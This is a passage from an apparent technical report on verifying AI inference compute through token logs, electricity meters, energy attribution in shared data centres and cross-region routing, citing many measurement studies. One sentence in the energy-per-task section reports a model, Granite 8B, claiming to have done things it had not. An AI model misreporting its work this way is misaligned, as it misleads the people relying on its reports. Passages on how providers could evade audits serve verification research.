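This tenfold undercount of tokens led to only a 1.6-fold undercount of energy, 4.8 kilowatt-hours instead of 7.8. A subagent's last call usually has its longest context, so it uses more energy than the others. The subagent's model was also often missing from the main log. The researchers had first assumed it was the main agent's model, but most of the calls had run on the much smaller Haiku. Another 17 subagents ran in the background and left no count in the main log. The researchers found logs for eight of these, which added 2.0 kilowatt-hours. Together, the corrections raised the estimate for the ten weeks from 105 to 110 kilowatt-hours, or about 5 per cent.

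The effect was small partly because fewer than 6 per cent of this engineer's agent tasks involved a subagent. If subagents had accounted for half of the logged energy, the same 1.6-fold error would have raised the total by about a third. The error would also have been larger if the subagents had run on Sonnet or Opus.

The logs can overstate usage too. Claude Code writes a separate record for each part of a response and copies the token count of the whole response into every one. Adding up the records would give 2.1 billion tokens instead of 0.99 billion, even after removing the duplicates that appear when a user resumes an old session.

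The undercount and the duplicates both arise in files on the customer's computer. The subagents' own logs contain a count for each call, so the provider's service evidently reported them all. An auditor with the provider's records of individual calls could avoid both errors, but would have to trust that the provider had handed over every record.

### Why a typical query misleads

Some providers publish the energy used by a typical prompt, as Google did for Gemini. Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated electricity use at Australian universities in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. In the simulation, multiplying such a figure by an institution's number of prompts underestimated electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 for present-day use and about 15 for a 2030 scenario with many more agents. However, a summary box in the same paper gives a range of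 two to six.

They trace the shortfall to two causes. The most demanding 10 per cent of requests used about 60 per cent of the energy, so the median was far below the mean. Counting visible prompts also leaves out the further model calls that agents make.

These figures are modelled and have wide margins. For a university of 20,000 students, simulated annual use in 2026 ranges from 3 to 47 megawatt-hours. The model also limits contexts to 128,000 tokens, which would exclude the typical Claude Code request, so it may understate the energy coding agents use.

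The Claude Code trace has the same skew. By the cache-aware estimate, the median call used 18.5 watt-hours and the mean was 64.7. Multiplying the median by the 3,829 calls gives 71 kilowatt-hours instead of the estimated total of 248, which is too low by a factor of 3.5 even though it counts every call.

### Missing records and poor conversion

Records that list every call separately, with all four token classes, would fix the errors that come from counting prompts instead of calls, losing subagents' calls or leaving out cached tokens. Monthly totals are not enough, because the amount of cache a model reads depends on the combination of context and output in each call. Suppose one call has a context of 10,000 tokens and another has 200,000. If the short-context call writes 1,000 tokens and the long-context call writes 100, the model reads about 30 million cache entries. If the outputs are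 swapped, it reads about 201 million, even though the totals in all four classes are the same.

In the Claude Code study, poor conversion from tokens to energy accounts for far more of the gap than missing calls do. From the same records, EcoLogits gave an estimate of 9.9 kilowatt-hours and the cache-aware formula gave 248. Recovering the subagents' missing calls changed the cache-aware estimate by 5 per cent, whereas changing the guess about model size alone moves it between 105 and 585 kilowatt-hours.

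A provider could remove that guess by disclosing its models' architecture to an auditor. With the architecture and complete records of calls, the auditor could calculate the required operations fairly precisely. To check that count against an electricity meter, the auditor would also need to know how many joules the operations should take, which the token records don't include. For the Sonnet request, at the lower guess of the model's size, cache reads take about 110 picojoules per operation with the fitted correction factors and about 30 at the H100's full-power rate. Choosing between these two figures requires metered energy data from chips serving contexts of that length.

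## Does a meter capture what token counts miss?

A meter captures the energy used by every model call that runs on the equipment behind it, including failed attempts and calls missing from the logs. But it gives only one total for all of them and misses any part of an agent run that takes place elsewhere. Energy measurements of complete agent runs now give some idea of how much these limits matter.

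### Has anyone measured a full agent run?

In *Where Should Agents Live?* (September 2026), Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues wrote that no published study had measured the energy use of a full agent run on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They calculated their own agents' energy use from token counts instead of measuring it.

Their statement was too sweeping. More than a year earlier, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) had quantified the energy use of agents running on the open-weight Llama 3.1 in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) gives measurements for web-browsing agents on an H100 chip, although its figure for an agent built on GPT-4, a closed model, is an estimate. The first version of *Energy per Successful Goal*, by Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), appeared in May 2026. Luo and colleagues published measurements of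 complete coding-agent runs in the same month as the claim, and *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, by Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), followed in October.

A narrower claim would have been safer, because none of the three newest studies checked its results with an external meter.

| Study | Tasks | Hardware | Source of the energy figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigrahy and colleagues | 31 types, from factual questions to conversations that need several tools | Intel computer, Nvidia GB10, Apple M4 | Chips' own counters, minus idle power |
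| Luo and colleagues | 50 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips | Chip counters and the server's management computer |
| Astekin and colleagues | Five kinds of software engineering work | Two servers and a workstation, with one to eight Nvidia chips | CodeCarbon software |

CodeCarbon is the least like a meter. It reads the counters of the processors and AI chips, estimates the energy used by memory, and attributes a share of the total to one program. Astekin and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the whole machine's energy use, since CodeCarbon is meant to leave out equipment the program isn't using. An eight-chip server draws a lot of power even when seven of its chips are idle, and a meter on its power cable would record all of it.

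Software can also misattribute energy if it tracks the wrong program. On the GB10, Panigrahy and colleagues found that the agent's program accounted for only 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of the energy, because the model ran in a separate server program. Astekin and colleagues also ran their models in a separate server program, so CodeCarbon may have missed some of the processor energy the models used.

### What an agent adds to a single call

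Panigrahy and colleagues compared each agent with a single call that gave the same model only the question. The agent made a plan, carried it out and wrote a final answer, starting again if a step failed. On six fixed questions of fact, logic and arithmetic, the agent used between 3.0 and 39.5 times as much energy as the single call when the model ran on the researchers' own machines.

On one maths problem, the single call wrote 130 tokens and used 142 joules. The agent solved the same problem in four calls, writing 778 tokens and using 853 joules. Both used about 1.1 joules per output token, so a token log covering all four calls would have shown almost the same sixfold increase as the energy counter. With contexts this short, counting tokens works well as long as the log includes every call.

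Failed attempts are easier to miss. In one run, the agent failed twice and succeeded on its third attempt, using 487 joules over 21 calls, with only a third of that energy going to the successful attempt. The researchers then forced some attempts to time out. On reasoning questions, each failure added about as much energy as a successful run, while the average energy per call changed by less than 15 per cent. On tasks that used tools, a single call that ran until its timeout could use up to 4.27 times the energy of a task that succeeded immediately. A meter would record the energy used by such a call, but a log that records tokens only when a reply arrives would omit the call.

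Astekin and colleagues tested teams of agents that check and refine one another's work. On average, one agent used 1.20 times as much energy as a direct query, two used 3.06 times as much and four used 6.36 times. The direct query still had the best average accuracy on four of the five tasks.

These multiples depend on the machine as well as the agents. By the study's averages, four agents used about 3.6 times the energy of a direct query on the server with eight H100s, 8.4 times on the workstation and 9.2 times on the other server. Some of the difference may arise because only the H100 server also ran a larger model. Results on the other server also varied widely. Even so, an auditor could not apply a multiple measured on one machine to another.

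### Energy per completed task

A figure for energy per task also depends on which tasks are in the denominator. Panigrahy and colleagues separate tasks that users submit, tasks that the agent finishes and tasks that it gets right. They gave four models the same 30 conversations, each of which required several tool calls:

| Model | Joules per submitted task | Joules per correct task |
|---|---|---|
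| Qwen3 30B | 983 | 1,145 |
| Granite 8B | 1,860 | None correct |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,223 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite finished every conversation but got none right. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, it had written its tool calls as ordinary text or claimed to have done things it had not. Customers care about the last column, but an auditor needs the energy of all submitted tasks, because wrong answers also use computing.

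Real software work takes far more energy. Luo and colleagues tested an agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and found that the whole server used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours) per SWE-bench task. At the server's average power, that corresponds to about 35 minutes per task.

Fortuna and colleagues estimated the energy used in a different repair task, fixing faults in small computer clusters. Based on token counts, a single agent on a 9-billion-parameter model used about 11 kilojoules per attempt. The two studies' tasks and models differ, but their energy figures probably differ mainly because Fortuna and colleagues assumed the chips served 64 requests at a time, while Luo and colleagues ran one agent alone.

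### A 63-fold gap that is mostly batching

Luo and colleagues report that their agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when it was busy answering chat requests. It would be easy to take this as the amount of work that token counts miss. Their other measurements suggest a different explanation:

| Work on the same server | Joules per output token |
|---|---|
| Chat, 16 new requests per second | 0.92 |
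| Maths problems, one at a time | 29.8 |
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 58.4 |

Maths problems run one at a time use 32 times as much energy per token as batched chat, although they involve no tools. The coding agent uses only twice as much as the maths problems, even with its longer contexts, repeated prefill and waiting for tools. Most of the 63-fold gap between batched chat and the coding agent therefore comes from running one request at a time.

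Commercial services do not normally run that way. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a study of large-scale deployments, estimates made outside production conditions can overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. The study also estimates that a query with 15 times as many tokens uses about 13 times as much energy, so at scale, energy use rises roughly in proportion to token count. An auditor who treated the laboratory agent's energy per operation as typical would therefore badly undercount a commercial provider's operations.

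### Following one run through the equipment

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model runs on AI chips in a data centre, but the agent's searches and tests run on ordinary processors, which may be in the same building or on the developer's laptop. The agent may also look something up on another company's website.

| Part of the run | Meter on the AI chips | Building meter | Token log |
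|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls that return a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lists every call |
| Model calls that time out | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Chips waiting for a tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cached context between calls | Only in the chips' own memory | Yes | Only when a call reads it |
| Tools on the provider's processors | No | Yes, if in the same building | Only the text they return |
| Tools on the customer's computer | No | No | Only the text they return |
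| Outside services | No | No | Only the text they return |

The building meter covers the most equipment, but it gives only a single total, which includes cooling and other customers' work. The token log is the only record here that identifies the task, though it covers the least equipment.

While a tool runs, the model's cached context must be stored, and providers have good reason to keep it close to the chips because moving it means sending so much data. For a workflow with four agents, Fortuna and colleagues calculate that passing on the text would mean sending 0.33 megabits, while passing on the cache would mean sending 18.9 gigabits. They estimate that sending text between agents accounts for less than 0.25 per cent of a workflow's energy, so an auditor can ignore the energy used by that traffic. The computing at the other end of the connection may use much more energy.

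Outside services are common even in research. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested used Wikipedia to answer questions and the online calculator Wolfram Alpha to solve equations. The electricity those services used would not appear on the meter of whoever ran the agent. If the outside service is itself an AI model, the meter misses inference. Panigrahy and colleagues ran some agents on a 70-billion-parameter model that Nvidia hosted remotely. Their own computer used about 14 joules for an average arithmetic task, which covers sending requests and waiting for replies but none of the model's computing.

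### How much energy do tools use?

Running time is a poor guide to an agent's token use because, as *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, each step includes time spent running a tool as well as generating text. An agent that starts an hour-long test may write only a few dozen tokens in that hour.

The processors used nearly a quarter of the server's energy during the coding tasks, which Luo and colleagues link to the commands and tests that the agent ran. However, the processors drew slightly more power, about 340 watts, when the server answered chat requests without tools. Most of their power therefore had little to do with tool use, so an auditor could not treat the processors' share as the energy used by tools.

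The power of the AI chips gives a better estimate. They drew about 800 watts while the model was working and 150 watts while a tool was running. In the maths tests, which used no tools, they drew about 840 watts. They averaged 785 watts over the coding tasks, which implies that tools were running for roughly 2 to 8 per cent of the time. The whole server would have drawn about 770 watts during those periods, so only 1 to 4 per cent of a task's energy was used while tools were running.

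This is a rough calculation from rounded figures for one server, but Fortuna and colleagues' model gives a similar result. In their example of a four-agent workflow, one tool call and one document search add about 1 per cent to the energy of the model calls. *KAIROS* (2026), which proposes a way to serve agents with less power, also identifies the chips running the model as the main consumer of power.

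The share could be much higher for agents that compile large programs or run simulations. It also depends on the hardware. Astekin and colleagues measured machines doing the same kinds of work and found that processors and memory used 3 per cent of the energy on the H100 server, 42 per cent on the workstation and 52 per cent on the other server.

A commercial provider would also waste less energy on waiting, because its chips can serve other customers while one agent's tool runs. When they do, the meter shows no pause.

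### Should tool use count as inference compute?

If inference means running a trained model, then compiling a program or searching a folder is not inference. Excluding such work also keeps the count manageable. Much of it is moving data and comparing text, which people don't usually measure in floating-point operations, and including it would extend an AI rule to a lot of ordinary computing.

The best argument for including tools is that they can replace work by the model. Panigrahy and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a calculation that it usually got wrong. A single call used 1,188 joules on average and was right in 3 of 30 attempts. An agent that passed the calculation to a calculator used 400 joules and was right in 27 of 30. A regulator who judged capability by inference compute would mistake the agent for the weaker system.

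For the energy total, the decision about tools matters less than the decision about which equipment to include. These are approximate figures for one SWE-bench task, based on the power readings of Luo and colleagues:

| What the total includes | Kilojoules | Compared with AI chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1,670 | 1.00 |
| AI chips, plus processors and memory while tools run | 1,690–1,730 | 1.01–1.04 |
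| AI chips, processors and memory throughout | 2,410 | 1.44 |
| Whole server | 2,989 | 1.79 |

Counting the tools raises the total by no more than about 4 per cent, while measuring the whole server raises it by 79 per cent. The model performed the same number of operations in every row. An auditor therefore has to know which equipment an electricity figure covers before converting it to operations, even if everyone agrees not to count the tools.

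The type of chip a program runs on doesn't determine whether it counts as a tool. Panigrahy and colleagues ran a small language model entirely on an Intel processor, so a rule that counted only AI chips would have missed that inference. A document search may also use a small model to compare the meaning of texts. A provider could exploit such a rule by moving some of its models to ordinary processors and describing them as tools.

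A workable rule would count every run of a trained model, regardless of the hardware or what the provider calls it, and list other tool use separately. It would also have to assign each outside model call to one company. Otherwise, an agent's provider and the company that runs the model could both report the same operations, or both could omit them.

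## Can the power of a shared data centre be divided among its users?

Many claims about inference compute concern one model or one customer, but a data centre's meter records only the building's total. Testing such a claim therefore requires attribution, which means dividing the measured energy among the models, customers or requests that shared the equipment. Several defensible methods of attribution give different answers from the same meter reading.

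### Why one reading covers many parties

Users' power use is mixed even within a single chip, because requests processed in a batch draw power together. One answer can also involve several models. Google's Gemini app, for instance, uses supporting models to route prompts and to score, rank and classify material, and these models also need machines to run on.

Providers also keep spare machines switched on for surges in traffic and for failures elsewhere. Machines in regular use are often lightly loaded too. On Computer Architecture Today, Falsafi writes that the largest cloud companies generally run their own work at over 50 per cent utilisation, but that servers used by typical cloud customers and tenants of rented space often run at only 12 to 18 per cent. At such levels, much of the electricity goes to keeping equipment ready, so how the power is divided depends heavily on who has to account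 for that electricity.

A company may train models and serve customers on the same fleet, moving chips between the two as demand changes. In a cloud data centre, one customer may rent whole servers while another buys tokens from a model that serves thousands of others. A meter on the feed to the rented servers can measure the first customer's power use, but no meter can isolate the second's, because that customer's requests run on the same chips as other customers' requests.

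### Two customers on one server

Suppose a server draws 1,000 watts when idle. Over 40 seconds it handles two requests in one batch, and its meter records 100 kilojoules. Customer A sends a document of 7,800 tokens and gets a 200-token answer, and A's request finishes after 10 seconds. Customer B sends 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and B's request runs for the full 40 seconds.

The idle draw accounts for 40 kilojoules, so the two requests together added 60. On its own, A's request would have added 20 and B's 50. Together they added less than 70 because the chip read the model's weights once for both requests while they were in the same batch.

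Splitting the energy in proportion to tokens gives A 80 of the 100 kilojoules, since A had 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens. Splitting it by time in the batch gives A only 20 kilojoules, since A was there for 10 seconds out of the two customers' combined 50.

Dividing by added energy is harder, because the amount a request adds depends on which request came first. If A came first, A added 20 kilojoules and B added 40. If B came first, B added 50 and A added 10. Averaging the two orders gives 15 for A and 45 for B. This is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. It doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the idle 40 kilojoules.

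| Rule | Customer A (kJ) | Customer B (kJ) | Nobody (kJ) | Total (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Time in the batch | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Added energy, idle split equally | 35 | 65 | 0 | 100 |
| Added energy, idle split by time | 23 | 77 | 0 | 100 |
| Added energy, idle left out | 15 | 45 | 40 | 100 |

A's share ranges from 15 to 80 kilojoules, yet every row agrees with the meter.

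Researchers also disagree about how to treat idle energy. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it and assigns it to no user, because the chip would draw that power whichever requests it ran. *FaasMeter* (2024), which divides the energy of servers that run small programs for many cloud customers, splits idle power evenly among the programs and divides the energy of the control software by how often each program runs. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts idle power while a chip is serving requests but not in the gaps between them. In its experiments, idle power made up 24 to 46 per cent of the energy divided.

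### Measurements of real batches

*JouleShare* tested how closely token counts track the energy each request adds. It ran all 255 combinations of requests within groups of eight to measure each request's Shapley value. When energy was divided by token count, roughly a quarter of each batch's energy went to the wrong requests on average. The error was about 5 per cent for ordinary chats on one model, but reached 46 per cent in groups that deliberately mixed short and long prompts.

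The later study by Luo, Wang and colleagues explains the error. Each time the chip runs a batch of requests through the model, it uses a fixed amount of energy, mostly to read the weights, plus a smaller amount for each request. With a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, one decoding step took 2.66 joules for a single request and 9.15 joules for a batch of 256. The energy a request uses therefore depends mainly on how many steps it takes part in. A long prompt adds many tokens but few steps, while a long answer adds a step for every token.

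One of their batches included a request with 4,157 input tokens and 124 output tokens. Dividing the batch's 1,324 joules in proportion to tokens, with each output token counted as five input tokens to match typical prices, assigned this request 356 joules, whereas its Shapley value was 127 joules.

Measuring Shapley values directly is impractical for a real service, since just 32 requests can be combined in more than four billion ways. Luo and colleagues propose a shortcut, StepSplit, which assigns each request its own energy plus an equal share of the fixed energy of every step it joins. StepSplit's results differed from the measured values by 0.4 to 6.4 per cent, compared with 13 to 72 per cent for token-based splits on the same measure.

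Splitting the fixed energy by time works less well. In one run, a step that processed a 7,142-token prompt lasted nearly 24 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. A time-based rule would have assigned a third of that step's fixed energy to each of two other requests that were only waiting for their next token.

Even under a fair rule, the energy assigned to a customer depends partly on how many other people are using the service. Luo and colleagues served the same 32 requests in a batch of 32 and then in a batch of 256. In the larger batch, the requests' fair shares fell to between 29 and 86 per cent of their earlier values, because more requests shared the fixed energy.

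A customer's fair share of the energy is also a poor guide to its share of the operations. The request with the long prompt accounted for 39 per cent of its batch's tokens and, at two operations per parameter per token, about the same share of the arithmetic, but it was responsible for less than 10 per cent of the energy. An auditor who divided the energy fairly and then converted every share to operations at the same rate would count only about a quarter of this request's operations. To check one customer's compute, an auditor would do better to calculate operations from the request records and use the meter to test the total for all customers.

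StepSplit also needs such records. Its input is the scheduler log, in which the serving software lists the requests it ran at each step, and only the provider has that log.

### How Google divided its fleet

The most detailed account of attribution in a large commercial service comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated the energy used by a text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025. They listed every model that served the app and used internal records to match each model to its computing jobs and to the machines assigned to those jobs. Readings from the machines' power supplies gave the average power in each hour. For each model, the calculation was then

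energy per prompt = sum of (power × time assigned × PUE) ÷ number of prompts

The sum covers every machine and every hour in a period of at least a day. PUE accounts for the campus's cooling and other overheads.

Attributing electricity to models is considerably easier than attributing it to customers, because the requests in a batch normally run on the same model. The total for one model therefore requires only a list of its machines and hours, without splitting any batch.

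Google's rule for idle machines is to charge them to the model and product for which they stand ready. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in total:

| Component | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Processors and main memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

Elsworth and colleagues also give a figure of 0.10 watt-hours from a narrower calculation, meant to resemble published benchmarks. Counting only the working AI chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 watt-hours, and using only the most efficient tenth of data centres lowers it further to 0.10. A company could therefore honestly report two figures that differ by a factor of 2.4 for the same service in the same month. Both figures leave out training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside Google's data centres.

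Elsworth and colleagues calculated the published median from each model's average energy per prompt, not from measurements of individual prompts. They ranked the models by that average and used the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If one model answered 60 per cent of prompts at an average of 0.24 watt-hours each and another answered the rest at 2.4, the published median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would be 1.10. They chose the median because a few very demanding prompts make the mean a poor description of a typical user.

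Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. Google reports that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to its models. An auditor who multiplied the latest prompt count by a year-old figure could overstate energy use more than thirtyfold.

### What critics and other providers have added

In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton credits Google with metering a working service, whereas others had relied on models or small tests. Critics in TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* objected mainly to how the study counted water and carbon. AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) makes a complaint more relevant to verification, that outsiders cannot check the results because Google did not release its data.

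Metering Google's machines would only partly solve this problem. Elsworth and colleagues report that the company moves models between machines in near real time as demand changes. An inspector with power readings from every machine would still need Google's own job records for the same hour to know which model each reading belonged to.

Other providers have disclosed less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what the figure covered or how the company had measured it. A month later the French company Mistral published an assessment of one of its models and reported that a 400-token answer accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. Neither disclosure shows how the company divided the energy used by shared machines.

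More than a year later, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how its models compared in energy use. Company totals are easier to find. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that Google's electricity use reached a record in 2025, but an auditor can't tell from a company-wide figure how much of the growth came from any particular model.

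Outsiders have tried to estimate how much energy closed models use. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* draws on more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware. It matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, then adds allowances for the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling. Heatmap News reported that, by this method, the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly four times as much energy on average as the companies' smaller ones. The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, while Google reports an average of 1.09 for its fleet, and that difference alone raises an estimate by a third. Such estimates may help a customer choose between models, but an auditor can't use them to check a provider's claims, because they include no measurements of the provider's machines.

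### Telling training from inference

An auditor who only wants to separate inference from training may not need job records, because chips behave differently during each. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label the runs.

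The program classified 98.2 per cent of runs correctly as training or not training. In the results section, this figure is the baseline for undisguised work, but in the abstract it covers the whole collection. The program missed 1.1 per cent of training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other runs as training. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the researchers trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but results were much worse between consumer and data-centre chips.

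Such error rates would be low enough for dividing a site's energy between training and inference. Suppose half the chips train models and half serve them, all at the same power. An auditor who added up the energy of the chips that the program labelled as inference would get a figure about 2 per cent too low. That error is far smaller than the uncertainty in converting joules to operations.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the readings, which come from the chips' own counters. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company monitoring its customers, but not for an inspector who distrusts the operator.

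Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the counters by clamping a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. The probe senses changes in current, and they recorded its signal ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It could recognise training mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference.

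An auditor could own such a probe, but would need physical access to the servers and probably staff on site. A commercial data centre might need thousands of probes. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and each recording contained only one kind of work.

A single meter for the whole facility would be much cheaper. Large training runs make this conceivable because their chips work in step. Bizo of the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, describes in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (2025) how the power drawn by training servers rises and falls almost in unison every second or two. The power drawn by ordinary servers changes at different times, so their combined load is fairly steady.

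*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. It needs at least two meter readings a second, so a rack unit that reports once a minute would be too slow.

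However, the researchers used only simulated power data. In the simulation, one large training run or inference service took up 90 per cent of the AI load at its peak. Training that used a small share of the power at a busy inference site would presumably be harder to find. Because the program detects training only by its rhythm, other work with a similar cycle can also set it off. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only served customers.

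Operators may also weaken the signal for ordinary engineering reasons, without meaning to evade inspectors. Large power swings strain electrical equipment, so Bizo advises operators to mix training with other loads, and Nvidia's latest chips have a feature that limits how fast their power changes.

Another option is to compare a chip's behaviour with recordings of the work its operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The program learned what the declared inference and idling looked like and flagged anything else. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training. But when Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the program flagged an idle chip almost all the time. The check works only if the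 recordings are complete and honest, so it still depends on the operator's account of what it runs.

Accuracy tends to fall when an operator disguises training as other work. Even a perfect classifier would recognise only the kind of computation, not its purpose, so it could not pick out inference that produces training data. None of these methods identifies the model being run or the customer being served.

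### What a shared meter can still settle

Sharing a data centre doesn't make claims about the whole site harder to check, because the parts have to add up to the metered total however the provider divides the energy. The narrower the claim, the more it depends on records that only the provider holds.

| Subject of the claim | What the meter shows | What the auditor needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
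| Whole site | Total energy | No attribution records |
| All inference at the site | Total energy, perhaps with signs of training | Which chips did which work, and when |
| One model | An upper limit | Jobs, machines, hours and reserved capacity for that model |
| One customer | An upper limit, or a total if the customer has separately metered servers | Requests in each batch, or rental records |
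| One request | Nothing useful | A log of every step |

The upper limit on a site's total compute is sometimes enough to verify a claim about one model. Suppose a site's A100 chips use 3 gigawatt-hours in a month, all of it on fp16 arithmetic. At the lowest measured energy per operation, they could perform slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations. No single model at the site can have exceeded that number, so a claim that one of them stayed below 10²⁵ there that month holds, however the electricity was divided. At a large site that runs dozens of models, this limit would usually be too high to help.

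When the limit is too high, an auditor can ask the provider to divide the total among its models, training runs and idle machines. A provider that left out a service would have energy it could not explain. But a provider could attribute some of the energy used by a model with a ceiling to a model without one, and the total would still match the meter reading. To catch that, the auditor would have to check the job records.

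A provider could avoid some of these disputes by running a regulated model on its own racks with its own meter. A claim about that model would then be a claim about a small site. This would be less efficient, because the provider could no longer use those machines for other models in quiet hours and would need separate spare capacity for surges in traffic.

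## What happens when requests are routed between regions and countries?

A provider with chips in several places can choose a site for each request, but a regulator can meter only the sites it has authority to inspect. A lower reading could therefore mean that the provider did less inference or that it sent a larger share abroad.

### Why requests move

Providers route requests between regions and countries mainly for capacity. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), AWS promotes worldwide routing as a way to handle unplanned bursts of traffic. Routing also keeps a service running when one location fails.

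Pricing also encourages customers to let providers choose where to process requests. AWS charges about 10 per cent less for requests that it may process anywhere, while Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10 per cent more on their newer models if the customer wants a particular location. But a nearby site usually responds fastest, and some laws and contracts require data to stay within a country or a group of countries.

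Moving a request can also change how much computing it needs. *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI* (Lyall and Li, 2026) explains that Google tries to send a request to the region that holds its cached prompt, but picks another if that region is too busy. The second region would presumably have to process the whole prompt again. For the typical Claude Code request described earlier, that would multiply the operations by at least 28.

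Several companies may serve the same model. Customers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, AWS operates the Bedrock version and Google operates one of the two versions on its cloud. Requests can also go through an intermediary, such as the service described in OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing*, which forwards them to other companies' endpoints (the addresses at which a service receives requests).

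### Location controls and logs

A Bedrock customer chooses a profile, which lists the Regions (AWS's term for groups of data centres in one area) that may process its requests. The example profile in AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* covers three Regions in the United States, and the software routes requests among them based on traffic, demand and resource use. A global profile covers every commercial Region, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

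AWS logs each of these requests in the source Region, where the customer's software made the call, and a field called inferenceRegion identifies the Region that processed it. This is the most useful location record any of the four vendors offers. However, the log is in the customer's account, where AWS keeps only 90 days of history by default. To add up one model's requests, an auditor would have to collect logs from every customer or obtain AWS's own records.

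Anthropic's inference_geo setting can be "us" or "global" and defaults to "global". The reply to each request includes the same field. A request marked "global" may run in any available location, so a regulator outside the United States cannot use the field to find out whether a request ran in its country. A separate setting controls where Anthropic runs code for customers, and its only option is the United States. An agent's code could therefore run in the United States while the model that wrote it runs on another continent.

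Google offers global, multi-region and regional endpoints. Google Cloud says customers who use the global endpoint "can't control or know" which region receives a request. Even for the regional endpoint in Iowa, Google Cloud's current documentation commits only to keeping requests within the United States, although Lyall and Li wrote in April 2026 that regional endpoints keep processing in a specific region, such as Iowa. Ansari notes that Google can log requests to other developers' models, such as Claude, only on regional endpoints.

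OpenAI lets eligible API customers store data in any of ten regions, but it guarantees local processing in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Usage statistics and billing information, which an auditor would want, may leave any of the ten regions. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises some business and education customers that work on AI chips will stay in the chosen region, though other steps, such as routing requests and extracting text from files, may happen elsewhere. This split suits a count of inference compute fairly well, because the model runs on the AI chips.

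Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as currently deployable, but cautions that the records show where a service admitted and routed a request, not which hardware ran it. A meter covers a building or a rack, but a Region contains several data centres, so even with a perfect log of a Region's requests, an auditor would not know which meter should have registered each one. These logs also come from the vendor's own software, so they are no more independent than its token counts.

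### One model, three sites, two countries

Suppose a provider serves one model from sites A and B in a country that requires meters, and from site C in a country that does not. The three sites do no other work. The figures below are invented, but the energy per operation is within the range that researchers have measured.

| Site | Meter required | Energy in a month (GWh) | Picojoules per operation | Operations |
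|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.0 | 2 | 3.60 × 10²⁴ |
| B | Yes | 2.0 | 4 | 1.80 × 10²⁴ |
| C | No | 1.2 | 6 | 0.72 × 10²⁴ |
| All three | | 5.2 | | 6.12 × 10²⁴ |

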